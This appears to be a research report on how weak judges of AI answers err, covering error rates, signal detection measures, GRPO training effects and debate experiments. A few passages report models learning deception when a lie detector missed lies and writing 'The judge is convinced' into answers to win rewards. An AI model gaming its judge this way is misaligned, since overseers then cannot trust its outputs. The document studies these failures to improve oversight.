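# Asymmetric costs of false acceptance and false rejection in AI oversight

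## The two errors of a weak judge and what they cost

In AI oversight, a weak judge is a person, model or program that accepts or rejects AI answers it could not reliably produce or fully check itself. It sometimes accepts a wrong answer (a false acceptance) and sometimes rejects a correct one (a false rejection). These errors seldom do equal harm, and the harm each does depends on whether the verdict is used to train the model or to decide whether an answer reaches the person who asked for it.

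*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests a weak judge on a stronger model's answers, using two language models from Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require the solver to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. Claude Opus 4.5 then read each puzzle and proposed solution and ruled the solution correct or incorrect. Working alone, Opus 4.6 solves 60.5% of the puzzles and Opus 4.5 only 28.8%, so on most of them the judge has no reliable solution of its own for comparison. The researchers could count the judge's mistakes because the puzzles come with an answer key. Creative writing and the design of scientific experiments have no such key, so developers may have only a judge's opinion to rely on.

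A judge can accept a wrong answer even when it is much larger than the solver. In an example from Wang (2026), *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, a small model had to say how many pictures three children drew in total. It correctly worked out that they drew 5, 8 and 28, but added these up to 31 instead of 41, and a judge almost five times its size accepted the solution. Judges also caught markedly fewer errors from strong solvers in the experiments of *Variation in Verification* (2025), where a range of models checked answers from a range of others. Strong models carry an early mistake through consistently, so the result reads like a sound solution, while weak models tend to contradict themselves.

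A judge can also be weak for lack of time. The essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that the central case for oversight is one in which people could understand any single AI action given enough time, but the AI takes far too many actions for them to study each one. For example, a programmer is a weak judge of a code change that needs a day's study if they have only ten minutes to review it.

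### The four outcomes

Suppose the judge reads 1,000 answers and 600 are correct, roughly the share Opus 4.6 gets right on its puzzles. The judge's verdicts in this table are invented for illustration.

| | Correct answers (600) | Wrong answers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts (600) | 480 correct acceptances | 120 false acceptances |
| Judge rejects (400) | 120 false rejections | 280 correct rejections |

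The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, here 120 of 400, or 30%. The false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects, here 120 of 600, or 20%. The judge makes each error 120 times, but the rates differ because it evaluates more correct answers than wrong ones. The base rate is the share of correct answers among all the answers it evaluates, here 60%.

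Each error rate has its own denominator, but published figures often use a different one. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, reports that roughly 60–65% of the errors of its three best judges were false acceptances. This share depends on how many wrong answers the judges saw, so readers cannot work out the false acceptance rate from it.

Pooled accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 76% in the table (480 plus 280, out of 1,000). A judge that accepted everything without reading it would still score 60%. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) encountered the same problem in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, which used 2,464 pass-or-fail criteria for investment-banking work by AI agents. The agents' work met 66.3% of the criteria, so a program that always answered "met" would be 66.3% accurate and would never catch a failure.

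The base rate also decides how many errors sit among the accepted answers. In the table, 120 of the 600 accepted answers are wrong, or one in five. Give the same judge harder questions, on which the solver is right only 20% of the time, and suppose its two error rates stay put. Out of 1,000 answers it now accepts 160 correct ones and 240 wrong ones, so most of what it lets through is wrong. (In practice the error rates would probably move as well, since harder questions are harder to judge.)

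### Threshold and discrimination

A judge bases its verdict on some amount of evidence, such as a probability that a model computes, a reviewer's sense of confidence, or a count of passed tests. The acceptance threshold is how much evidence of correctness the judge requires before it accepts. Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections.

A judge's discrimination is how well it tells correct answers from wrong ones, wherever its threshold is set. To separate discrimination from the choice of threshold, Wang asked each judge model whether a solution's final answer was correct, turned the relative probability of "Yes" and "No" into a score, and set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of the correct answers. Before any training against the judges, one with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) accepted 22% of a small model's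 wrong answers, while one from the same family with 1.5 billion parameters accepted 56%. Both had a false rejection rate of 20%, so the gap reflects discrimination alone.

The usual measure of discrimination is d′ ("d-prime"). It assumes that the judge's scores for correct answers and for wrong answers form two bell curves of the same width. The distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is d′. When d′ is zero, the curves coincide and the judge is guessing. The judge in the table has a d′ of about 1.37.

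The judge can move its threshold without changing d′. Under the bell-curve assumption, a stricter threshold that accepts only 40 of the 400 wrong answers will accept about 320 of the 600 correct ones, and a looser threshold that accepts 200 wrong answers will accept about 548 correct ones. The judge's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the share of correct answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted, for every possible threshold. A better judge has a curve that bows further towards the corner where it accepts every correct answer and no wrong one. Youden's index, J, is the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted at a single point on the curve. At the table's threshold, J is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50.

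The best threshold depends on the cost of each kind of error. Moving from the table's threshold to the stricter one removes 80 false acceptances and adds 160 false rejections. The stricter threshold is therefore better only if the cost ratio, which is the cost of a false acceptance divided by the cost of a false rejection, is above 2. A general formula gives the best threshold from the cost ratio and the base rate.

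The distinction between threshold and discrimination comes from signal detection theory, which grew out of radar work in the 1940s and early 1950s. David Green and John Swets set it out for the study of human perception in *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966). They criticised older methods for confusing how well people sense a signal with how readily they report one. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same analysis to language models that audit other models, and calls the threshold by its traditional name, the criterion.

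### What each error costs in training

Developers mainly use a judge's verdict to train the model or to decide whether to release something to users.

Training on verdicts is a form of reinforcement learning. The model answers a question, the judge's verdict becomes a reward (1 for accepted, 0 for rejected), and the training program adjusts the model to make rewarded behaviour more likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It samples several answers to the same question and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on the reasoning model that made the method popular, describes groups of 16. If the judge accepts 4 answers out of 16, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each accepted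 answer scores +1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the model as becoming more like the answers marked correct and less like the others.

If one of four accepted answers in a group of 16 is wrong, it scores the same +1.73 as the other three, and training makes that error more likely. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward programs, that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts. The effect is strongest when few answers are accepted. A single accepted answer in a group of that size scores +3.87, so on a hard question where every answer is wrong, one false acceptance is reinforced more than twice as strongly as it would be as one of four.

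Elasky and colleagues say that a false acceptance teaches the model that flawed reasoning is fine, while a false rejection only withholds a reward from a good answer. This slightly understates the harm of a false rejection under GRPO. In the example, a correct answer that the judge rejects scores −0.58, and training pushes the model away from it. If the rejected answer was the only correct one and the judge accepts none of the others, all 16 rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Training then fails to strengthen a capability that the model had at least occasionally.

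A wrongly accepted answer may also be deceptive, in which case training rewards lying. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) describes experiments in which a lie detector, a program that flags answers it judges deceptive, helped determine the rewards. Once the detector missed more than about 30% of lies, models trained with GRPO gave deceptive answers to the overwhelming majority of questions. Deception can rise out of proportion to the miss rate because a model in training can learn which wrong answers will be accepted. These exploitable false acceptances should therefore be weighted separately from other errors.

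The harm from a false rejection depends on what happens next. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) compares two ways to handle truthful answers that a detector wrongly flags. The first is deferral, which sends the flagged answer to a more discerning and more expensive labeller instead of accepting or rejecting it, so the error leads to an unnecessary check. The second gives the truthful answer the same negative reward as a lie, which distorts the data behind all later training.

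### What each error costs in approval

When a judge evaluates a single answer, a false acceptance passes an error on to a user, who may act on it. If the answer is a code change, the error may be a security hole that stays in the product for years. A false rejection leaves good work unused, and somebody has to redo it, check it again or do without it.

The losses from false rejection can be large. Chen and colleagues had five language models review restaurant recommendations against a customer's stated criteria. Some recommendations were correct, and others contained a planted mistake. The reviewers caught practically every mistake, but one also rejected 58% of the correct recommendations. It rejected 96% of them when each recommendation came with a detailed account of how the assistant had supposedly checked it.

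A judge can also decide whether a whole model is reliable or safe enough to release. If it approves the model, everything it overlooked reaches every user at once. A false rejection withholds all of the model's useful work, at least until someone repeats the assessment. Both errors do far more harm here than they do for a single answer, and the two harms may not grow in the same proportion, so a cost ratio worked out for single answers cannot be assumed to hold for releases.

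### What "positive" means

Researchers mostly call these errors false positives and false negatives, but they disagree about which is which. Studies of rewards treat acceptance as the positive outcome. In Gupta and Joshi, and in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a study of GRPO with faulty rewards, a false positive is a wrong answer that earned a reward. Studies of overseers and lie detectors usually treat the alarm as the positive outcome. For Chen and colleagues, a false alarm is a correct recommendation that the overseer rejected, and in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, a false positive is a truthful answer that the detector flagged. A low false positive rate therefore means that few wrong answers were accepted in studies of rewards, but usually means that few correct answers were rejected or flagged in studies of overseers and lie detectors.

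Related terms such as "recall" also reverse meaning between studies. Gupta and Joshi use "recall" for the share of correct answers that a checker accepts, so a recall of 0.9 means a false rejection rate of 10%. Dücker and colleagues count an unmet criterion as the positive case, so for them a recall of 0.9 means a false acceptance rate of 10%. From here on, this report uses "false acceptance" and "false rejection", with each study's figures converted to match.

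## Measuring both error rates instead of one accuracy figure

Pooled accuracy is an average of two success rates: the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The base rate sets the weight of each. With b for the base rate, FR for the false rejection rate and FA for the false acceptance rate:

accuracy = b × (1 − FR) + (1 − b) × (1 − FA)

Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are correct, so b is 0.8. A judge that accepts everything scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0, or 80%. A judge that makes each error 20% of the time scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 80%. The first judge accepts all 200 wrong answers. The second accepts only 40 of them but rejects 160 correct ones. A third judge could catch every wrong answer, reject a quarter of the correct ones, and still score 80%.

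All three judges make 200 mistakes in 1,000 answers, so all three have an accuracy of 80%. Choosing a judge by accuracy treats a false acceptance and a false rejection as equally bad, usually without anyone having decided that they are. The ranking also depends on the share of answers that are correct. If only 500 of the 1,000 were correct, the same judges, with the same error rates, would score 50%, 80% and 87.5%.

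Researchers sometimes replace accuracy with a figure that is harder to inflate. Elasky and colleagues use macro-F1 because a judge that gives the same verdict by default could score well on accuracy. For each verdict, F1 combines how often the verdict is right with the share of answers deserving that verdict that receive it, and macro-F1 averages the two results. In the example with 800 correct answers, macro-F1 is 0.44 for the judge that accepts everything, 0.74 for the judge with 20% of each error and 0.76 for the judge that catches every wrong answer. The first judge scores much lower than the other two, but those two score almost the same, although one accepts 40 wrong answers and the other accepts none.

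### When accuracy falls and detection does not

The restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues shows that a change in accuracy can be misleading. Each of its 19 tasks contains a customer's request with several criteria, a few candidate restaurants, excerpts from real Yelp reviews and an assistant's recommendation. The recommendation either meets every criterion or violates exactly one, in which case one of the excerpts reveals the violation. In one task, the customer wants a French restaurant in Nashville that suits a tight budget. The wrong recommendation is expensive, and a reviewer complains of an $80 "substandard meal for two".

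The researchers kept the recommendation and the reviews fixed and varied the assistant's account of its own work. The assistant gave no account, a four-step summary, a detailed walk through each criterion, or a detailed walk with an added claim that it had re-examined one criterion. When the recommendation was wrong, that criterion was the one it violated. The researchers also varied whether each excerpt named the restaurant it described. Five AI overseers judged every combination three times, which makes 5 × 19 × 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 4,560 judgments, of which 4,551 were usable.

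These are the pooled results for excerpts that did not name the restaurant:

| Assistant's account | Accuracy | Wrong recommendations rejected | Correct recommendations rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 99% | 39% | 2.42 |
| Summary | 0.75 | 99% | 50% | 2.25 |
| Detailed | 0.70 | 100% | 60% | 2.66 |
| Detailed, with a claim of re-checking | 0.70 | 100% | 60% | 2.68 |

Half of the recommendations were correct, so the first accuracy figure is 0.5 × 0.61 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.80. The whole loss of accuracy came from overseers rejecting correct recommendations. They missed almost no mistakes at any level, and 98% of their rejections of wrong recommendations named the criterion that the restaurant violated. A reader who saw only the first column might wrongly conclude that a confident account makes overseers miss mistakes, which is a common worry about AI judges.

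The overseers differed widely in how much their false rejection rates rose between no account and the most elaborate one. The rate rose from 58% to 96% for Qwen3-Next-80B (the overseer mentioned earlier), from 53% to 75% for MiniMax-M2.5, and from 37% to 58% for Gemma-3-27B. It rose much less for the two Claude models, from 22% to 30% for Opus 4.6 and from 26% to 37% for Opus 4.7. Across all five, each step towards a more elaborate account multiplied the odds of a false rejection by 1.44.

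Some false rejections came from how the evidence was displayed. When excerpts did not name the restaurant, about 60% of the reasons overseers gave for false rejections were that they could not tell which restaurant a review described. Naming the restaurant eliminated that complaint and cut Qwen's false rejections under the most elaborate account from 96% to 65%. Even then, the three models other than Claude made more false rejections as the account became more detailed. In about half of the remaining cases, the overseer treated a criterion that no review confirmed as one the restaurant failed. Qwen's stated confidence did not help identify these errors. It averaged 94.4 out of 100 when the model wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

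### Did only the threshold move?

Chen and colleagues conclude from very few judgments that elaborate accounts move the overseer's threshold without impairing its discrimination, since d′ in the table stays roughly level.

To calculate d′, the researchers take the share of wrong recommendations rejected and the share of correct ones rejected. They convert each share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, and subtract the second from the first. A share of 60% converts to 0.25 and 98% to 2.05, but 100% converts to infinity. They therefore apply a standard correction, which adds half a rejection to the number of rejections and one judgment to the total number of judgments.

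The study's design gives 285 judgments of wrong recommendations for each row of the table. With no account, the overseers missed 1.4% of them, or four. With a detailed account, they missed none. After the correction, the shares they caught are 98.4% and 99.8%, which convert to 2.15 and 2.92 standard deviations. This increase of 0.77 offsets the rise in false rejections, so d′ does not fall. Had the overseers missed four again, with the other results unchanged, d′ would have dropped to 1.90, suggesting a loss of discrimination.

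Not all of the individual overseers fit the conclusion. Qwen judged 57 wrong recommendations at each level, and the published figures imply that it caught all of them both with no account and with the most elaborate one. Its false rejection rate rose from 58% to 96%, and its corrected d′ fell from about 2.2 to 0.7. Gemma went from three misses to none, and its d′ rose from about 1.9 to 2.2, which fits a stricter threshold much better than Qwen's results do.

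Qwen's low figure is not reliable evidence of lost discrimination, because it had no misses to count and its true d′ could be far higher at either level. The experiment shows that elaborate accounts cause false rejections, but its mistakes were too easy to catch to test whether discrimination changed as well. Subtler mistakes that overseers missed perhaps 10% or 20% of the time would make that test possible. Knowing whether the threshold or discrimination changed matters in practice because a more lenient threshold can undo a threshold shift but cannot restore lost discrimination.

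### What oversight experiments report

In many oversight experiments, researchers report accuracy first, even when they have the data to calculate both error rates. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, asked 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants first gave their own estimate, then read an answer by GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always correct. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received research suggestions written by GPT-4.

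GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants with the suggestions scored 73% and those without scored 74%, so neither group did better than someone who always agreed with GPT-4. Accuracy alone does not show how often participants agreed with it. If GPT-4 gave 36 correct answers and 12 wrong ones, a score of 74% could come from a judge who accepts every wrong answer and rejects 1% of the correct ones, one who accepts half of the wrong answers and rejects 18% of the correct ones, or one who accepts a fifth of the wrong answers and rejects 28% of the correct ones.

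The researchers analysed participants' confidence separately for questions GPT-4 got right and wrong. Participants moved more strongly towards its answer when it was correct, so they could partly tell right answers from wrong ones. However, online research also made them more confident in the wrong answers. One participant became surer of a wrong answer after finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

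Overall accuracy can hide an improvement on the questions that a model gets wrong. In an earlier experiment with 192 people, half read the model's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the longer version of the study, reports that these arguments improved participants' accuracy on the questions that the model got wrong but gave no overall advantage. If a model is right 75% of the time, an eight-point improvement on its wrong answers adds only two points to overall accuracy, and a small loss on its correct answers can cancel that gain.

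Accuracy can also rise without any improvement in oversight. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people working with a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on a test of factual knowledge, participants who ended with the correct answer had exchanged fewer messages with the model than those who ended with a wrong one (4.5 against 5.6 on average). Those who exchanged none did best. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy is more accurate than the person or the model alone, but it catches none of the model's errors on questions the person cannot answer, which are where a weak judge needs help.

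### One judge under four conditions

The debate study by Elasky and colleagues gives enough detail to calculate both error rates. They showed Claude Opus 4.5 the bare solution to each puzzle, and also tried adding either a defence by the solver, which researchers call consultancy, or a critic. The critic was another copy of the stronger model and could agree with the solution or object to it. The study reports each error as a share of all verdicts. About 47 of the 119 solutions were wrong and 72 were correct. Dividing the number of false acceptances by the first figure and the number of false rejections by the second gives the rates below.

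| What Opus 4.5 read | Accuracy | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 63% | 40% | 35% |
| Solution and solver's defence | 70% | 70% | 4% |
| Solution and critic's opening statement | 80% | 49% | 1% |
| Solution and full debate | 81% | 47% | 1% |

The solver's defence raised accuracy by seven points, but it also raised the false acceptance rate from 40% to 70%. With the defence, the judge accepted 22 correct solutions it had been rejecting and 14 more wrong ones, so accuracy rose overall. A developer who chose between these two conditions by accuracy and then trained on the verdicts would reward far more wrong answers.

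Other single figures do not settle which condition is better. Youden's index is about 0.25 in both, which suggests no change, but under the bell-curve assumption d′ roughly doubles, from 0.6 to 1.2, a large improvement by that measure.

The table also qualifies the study's main conclusion that debate helps mostly by stopping judges from accepting wrong answers. Compared with the solver's defence, the full debate cuts Opus 4.5's false acceptance rate from 70% to 47%. (The paper puts the fall at 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points for the three judges that debate helped, but those are shares of all verdicts.) Compared with the bare solution, debate slightly raises the false acceptance rate, and its benefit comes entirely from fewer false rejections. The pattern was reversed when another judge, Qwen3.5-35B, checked computer programs. Adding the critic's opening statement made it 35 points less likely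 to accept a wrong program and hardly changed how it treated correct ones. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a plain-language account of the work by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, warns that "raw accuracy can hide the direction of the mistakes".

The two errors also seem to have different causes. The researchers had a language model classify the judges' written reasoning. Judges that accepted wrong answers had mostly checked too little. On the puzzles, they adopted the solver's rule and went through its worked examples, but did not test the rule on the held-out grid it had to apply to. Judges that rejected correct answers had usually put in the effort but made a mistake in their reasoning. One judge rejected a correct program because of a supposed bug in how it handled the start of a list, although the line above already prevented that bug. No person checked these classifications, so the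 percentages based on them are uncertain, but the pattern suggests that fixing one error may do little to reduce the other.

### Why a choice between two answers has no acceptance threshold

Much of the earlier research on debate used a different task, in which the judge chose between two answers knowing that exactly one was correct. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested debate on questions about a passage that the judge could not read. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate helped in that setting, partly because the debaters could quote the hidden passage. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic, and found smaller gains over consultancy.

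A judge that must choose between two answers only needs to decide which has more evidence for it, not how much evidence is enough. If a lenient judge adds the same amount to every answer's score, that amount cancels out in the comparison. The lenient judge therefore makes the same choices as a strict one that is equally able to tell correct answers from wrong ones. Every mistake is also both a false acceptance and a false rejection, because the judge accepts the wrong answer and rejects the correct one.

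Under signal detection theory's bell-curve assumption, the difference between the two answers' scores has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2. The judge therefore chooses correctly with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(x) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of x. The judge in the first table of this report, with a d′ of 1.37, would choose correctly about 83% of the time. This percentage is a useful measure of discrimination, but it doesn't determine which pair of error rates the judge would produce in an accept-or-reject task.

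The choice also comes with a guarantee that one of the two answers is correct, which oversight rarely provides. When both answers are wrong, a judge forced to choose still endorses one of them.

In consultancy, the judge hears a case for one answer and accepts or rejects it. Many early experiments assigned the consultant the wrong answer half of the time. With that split, pooled accuracy is the average of the judge's success rates at accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, and a judge that always agrees with the consultant scores 50%. Recchia and colleagues report that judges in the experiments by Khan and colleagues agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. This is a reason to worry about false acceptance, but accuracy measured with an even split does not predict accuracy for a model that is right 75% or 90% of the time. Fabien Roger proposed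 open consultancy in 2024, and Kenton and colleagues adapted it as a comparison. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it chose, which is closer to how people use AI models.

Prover–verifier games, which Kirchner and colleagues tested in 2024, also keep the accept-or-reject decision. They train a strong model to write solutions that a small verifier can check. Because the verifier evaluates one solution at a time, it can accept a wrong solution or reject a correct one. The method aims for solutions that are easy to follow, but a readable solution can still have a wrong conclusion.

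### Which way real judges err

Gupta and Joshi collected error rates for many of the programs and models that supply rewards in training. The table shows some of their figures, converted to the terms used here. A rule-based checker compares a final answer with an answer key, while a rubric judge decides whether a response meets each item on a list of criteria.

| Judge | Task | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
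|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0% | 10.4% |
| Rule-based checkers | Mathematics, averages | not given | 7–14% |
| Rule-based checkers | General science | not given | 42–65% |
| Language model as judge | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| Weak rubric judge | Medicine | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Weak rubric judge | Science | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score answers | Mathematics, with artificially corrupted wrong answers | 2.0% | 39.2% |

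Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. They compare notation as well as content, so a checker may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. The error rate depends heavily on the checker's settings. In one audit, four configurations of widely used checkers rejected between 4.8% and 46.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the key. AI judges mostly err by accepting wrong answers, probably in part because of the superficial checking that Elasky and colleagues observed.

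The exceptions are large enough to rule out setting a threshold by the type of judge. AceMath-7B-RM is a language model, yet its false rejection rate is almost 20 times its false acceptance rate. Rules can also err towards acceptance, as one checker did by accepting any answer that was off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more. Test suites often accept wrong programs because the tests are incomplete, but when language models wrote replacement tests, 61.9% of those tests were defective and rejected the reference solution. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of error depends on what the checker tests and who built it.

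The rows come from studies that used different answers and different standards of truth, so they show which way each judge tends to err but can't be used to rank the judges. The judge in the last row may falsely accept wrong answers more often in use than its figure suggests, because artificial corruptions can be easier to spot than a strong model's own mistakes.

### How to measure the two rates

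The first step is to decide what "correct" means. A solution can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and a judge that accepts it has made a mistake only if the reasoning is supposed to count. In trial debates on mathematics problems, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached correct answers through illogical steps.

The evaluator then needs a set of correct answers and a set of wrong ones, labelled by an answer key, by experts, or by some other check stronger than the judge. Choosing the size of each set separately helps, because a random sample of 300 answers at a base rate of 80% contains only about 60 wrong ones, too few for a precise false acceptance rate. Oversampling wrong answers does not distort either error rate, because each rate is calculated from only one kind of answer. It does distort pooled accuracy and the share of accepted answers that are wrong,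 so the evaluator needs the base rate from an ordinary random sample to calculate these.

Errors in the labels matter most when the judge is good. Suppose that 15 of 300 answers labelled wrong are actually correct, and that the judge accepts 80% of correct answers. It will accept about 12 of the 15, so its false acceptance rate will appear to be 4% even if it never accepts a wrong answer. Such labelling errors are common. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that collected a model's wrong answers and later found that 16.4% of them were correct, because the answer key was incomplete or the comparison had failed. A person should therefore recheck every apparent false acceptance before counting it.

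### Auditing rejected answers

When there is no answer key, checking only the accepted answers, which are the ones that reach users or earn rewards, gives neither error rate. In the first table of this report, the judge accepted 600 answers, of which 120 were wrong. Unless someone checks the 400 rejected answers, we don't know how many of them were correct. If all 400 were wrong, the judge accepted 120 of 520 wrong answers (23%) and rejected no correct ones. If all 400 were correct, the judge accepted every wrong answer.

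An auditor can estimate both error rates by checking a small sample from each group. Suppose 600 answers were accepted and 400 rejected. The auditor checks 100 accepted answers and finds 20 wrong, then checks 100 rejected answers and finds 30 correct. Scaled up to the full groups, this gives an estimated 120 false acceptances and 120 false rejections. The other 280 rejected answers were wrong, so the false acceptance rate is 120 out of 120 + 280 wrong answers, or 30%. The other 480 accepted answers were correct, so the false rejection rate is 120 out of 120 + 480 correct answers, or 20%. The sample counts must be scaled up before calculating these rates because the auditor checked a quarter of the rejected answers but only a sixth of the accepted ones.

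Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of 226,000 answers that rule-based checkers had rejected. The audit found that 38.5% of them were correct.

### Measuring on the current model's answers

A judge's error rates depend on the answers it sees. Restaurant recommendations with one visible flaw produced almost no false acceptances, while Opus 4.5 accepted at least 40% of the wrong puzzle solutions in every condition. An evaluator should therefore test the judge on a sample of answers from the model it will oversee, on the same tasks, and show it exactly what it will see in use, including any explanation or defence.

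The rates also change as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the false acceptance rate of a judge without an answer key rose from 32% to 83% as the answering model became stronger. The judge's false rejection rate was 49% on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. A judge can therefore make more of both errors when a model begins to solve harder problems, and separate rates for easy and hard questions will show this sooner than an average.

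That study compared answering models of different strengths rather than following one model through training. More direct evidence comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which trained models with rewards from an AI judge. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth declined during training. A deliberately weakened judge started with a lower correlation, and when the solver could reply to its critic, this correlation declined about as fast as it did for the standard judge without replies. Models trained without a critic learned to write remarks such as "The judge is convinced" into their answers, which suggests that false acceptances were growing, though a correlation cannot show which error changed. For judges that do have an answer key, Gupta and Joshi regard this kind of drift as a hypothesis. They recommend measuring both error rates at the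 start and end of training, and a long run probably needs measurements in between.

### How many answers to label

The precision of the false acceptance rate depends on the number of wrong answers in the sample, and the precision of the false rejection rate depends on the number of correct ones. For a rate p measured on n answers, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). If a judge accepts 30% of 100 wrong answers, the margin is about nine percentage points, and halving it takes 400 wrong answers. The 70% false acceptance rate of Opus 4.5 was measured on 47 wrong solutions, so its margin is about 13 points.

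This formula fails when the judge makes no errors in the sample, since it gives a margin of zero, so a direct calculation works better. If the true false acceptance rate is p, the chance of seeing no false acceptances among n independent wrong answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest plausible rate at 95% confidence, which is close to 3/n. For 300 wrong answers, the limit is 1%. If the judge accepts one of the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 wrong answers with no false acceptances. If 80% of answers are correct, an evaluator would need to draw about 1,500 answers at random to find 300 wrong ones, and about 15,000 to find 3,000.

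The wrong answers must also be independent of one another. In the study by Chen and colleagues, overseers that read detailed accounts rejected the wrong recommendation in all 285 judgments, but these covered only 19 different recommendations, each judged three times by five overseers. Repeating the judgments helps measure how consistent the overseers are on those 19 tasks but provides very little evidence about how they would do on others. If each task is counted once, zero misses in 19 leaves a false acceptance rate of up to about 15% plausible for new tasks of the same kind. Treating all 285 judgments as independent would misleadingly lower that limit to about 1%.

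## Computing the best acceptance threshold

The best acceptance threshold is the one with the lowest expected cost. Finding it takes the base rate and the cost of each error as well as the judge's error rates. The calculation starts with a single answer. Let p be the probability that the answer is correct, given everything the judge has seen, and let C_FA and C_FR be the costs of a false acceptance and a false rejection. Accepting the answer is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and rejecting it is a mistake with probability p, so:

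expected cost of accepting = (1 − p) × C_FA

expected cost of rejecting = p × C_FR

The judge should accept when the first cost is no greater than the second. Solving (1 − p) × C_FA ≤ p × C_FR for p gives the rule:

accept when p ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + C_FR)

If the two errors cost the same, the judge should accept any answer that is at least 50% likely to be correct. If a false acceptance costs 10 times as much as a false rejection, the threshold rises to 10/11, or about 91%, and at 100 times as much it is about 99%. If a false rejection costs three times as much as a false acceptance, the threshold falls to 25%, and the judge should accept many answers that are probably wrong. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out this rule for two-way decisions in general. In its example, a bank refuses a large credit card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate.

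### Measuring each cost against the right decision

C_FA is the extra cost of accepting a wrong answer instead of rejecting it, and C_FR is the extra cost of rejecting a correct answer instead of accepting it. Elkan uses a published table of bank loan costs to show how easily people lose track of what each cost is measured against. The table lists a cost of 5 for lending to a customer who defaults, 1 for refusing a customer who would have repaid, and 0 for either correct decision. But a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whether or not the applicant would have repaid. Measured from the bank's position before the decision, a refusal costs nothing, a default costs 5 and a repaid loan earns 1.

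Both versions give the same threshold. Lending to a defaulter is 5 worse than refusing, and refusing a good customer is 1 worse than lending, so the bank should lend when repayment is at least 5/6 likely. The published table has the wrong totals, which matters to anyone using it to decide whether the lending business is worth running. The threshold does change if the bank counts the profit of 1 twice, as a gain when it lends and as a loss when it refuses. C_FR then becomes 2 and the threshold falls to 5/7. An AI developer would make the same mistake by counting an hour of work as a gain when an answer is accepted and as a loss when it is rejected.

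The costs can also differ from one case to the next. In Elkan's credit card example, refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20 and refusing a legitimate one loses it $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. Under the rule, the bank should approve a $10 payment if it is at least 60% likely to be legitimate, but a $1,000 payment only if it is at least 96% likely to be. A judge of code changes could likewise demand more evidence for a change to a login system than for a spelling correction.

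### From probability to strength of evidence

The same rule can be written in terms of the evidence in a particular answer. The likelihood ratio, L, is how many times more often the judge sees evidence like this in a correct answer than in a wrong one. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the answer is correct are the odds before looking, b/(1 − b), multiplied by L. The judge should accept when those odds reach the cost ratio, which means:

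accept when L ≥ ((1 − b)/b) × (C_FA/C_FR)

The right-hand side is the share of wrong answers divided by the share of correct ones, multiplied by the cost ratio. One factor can favour acceptance while the other favours rejection, as Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024) illustrate in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*. In the terms used here, suppose correct answers are twice as common as wrong ones, but a false acceptance costs three times as much as a false rejection. The required likelihood ratio is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, so the judge should lean towards rejection even though most answers are correct.

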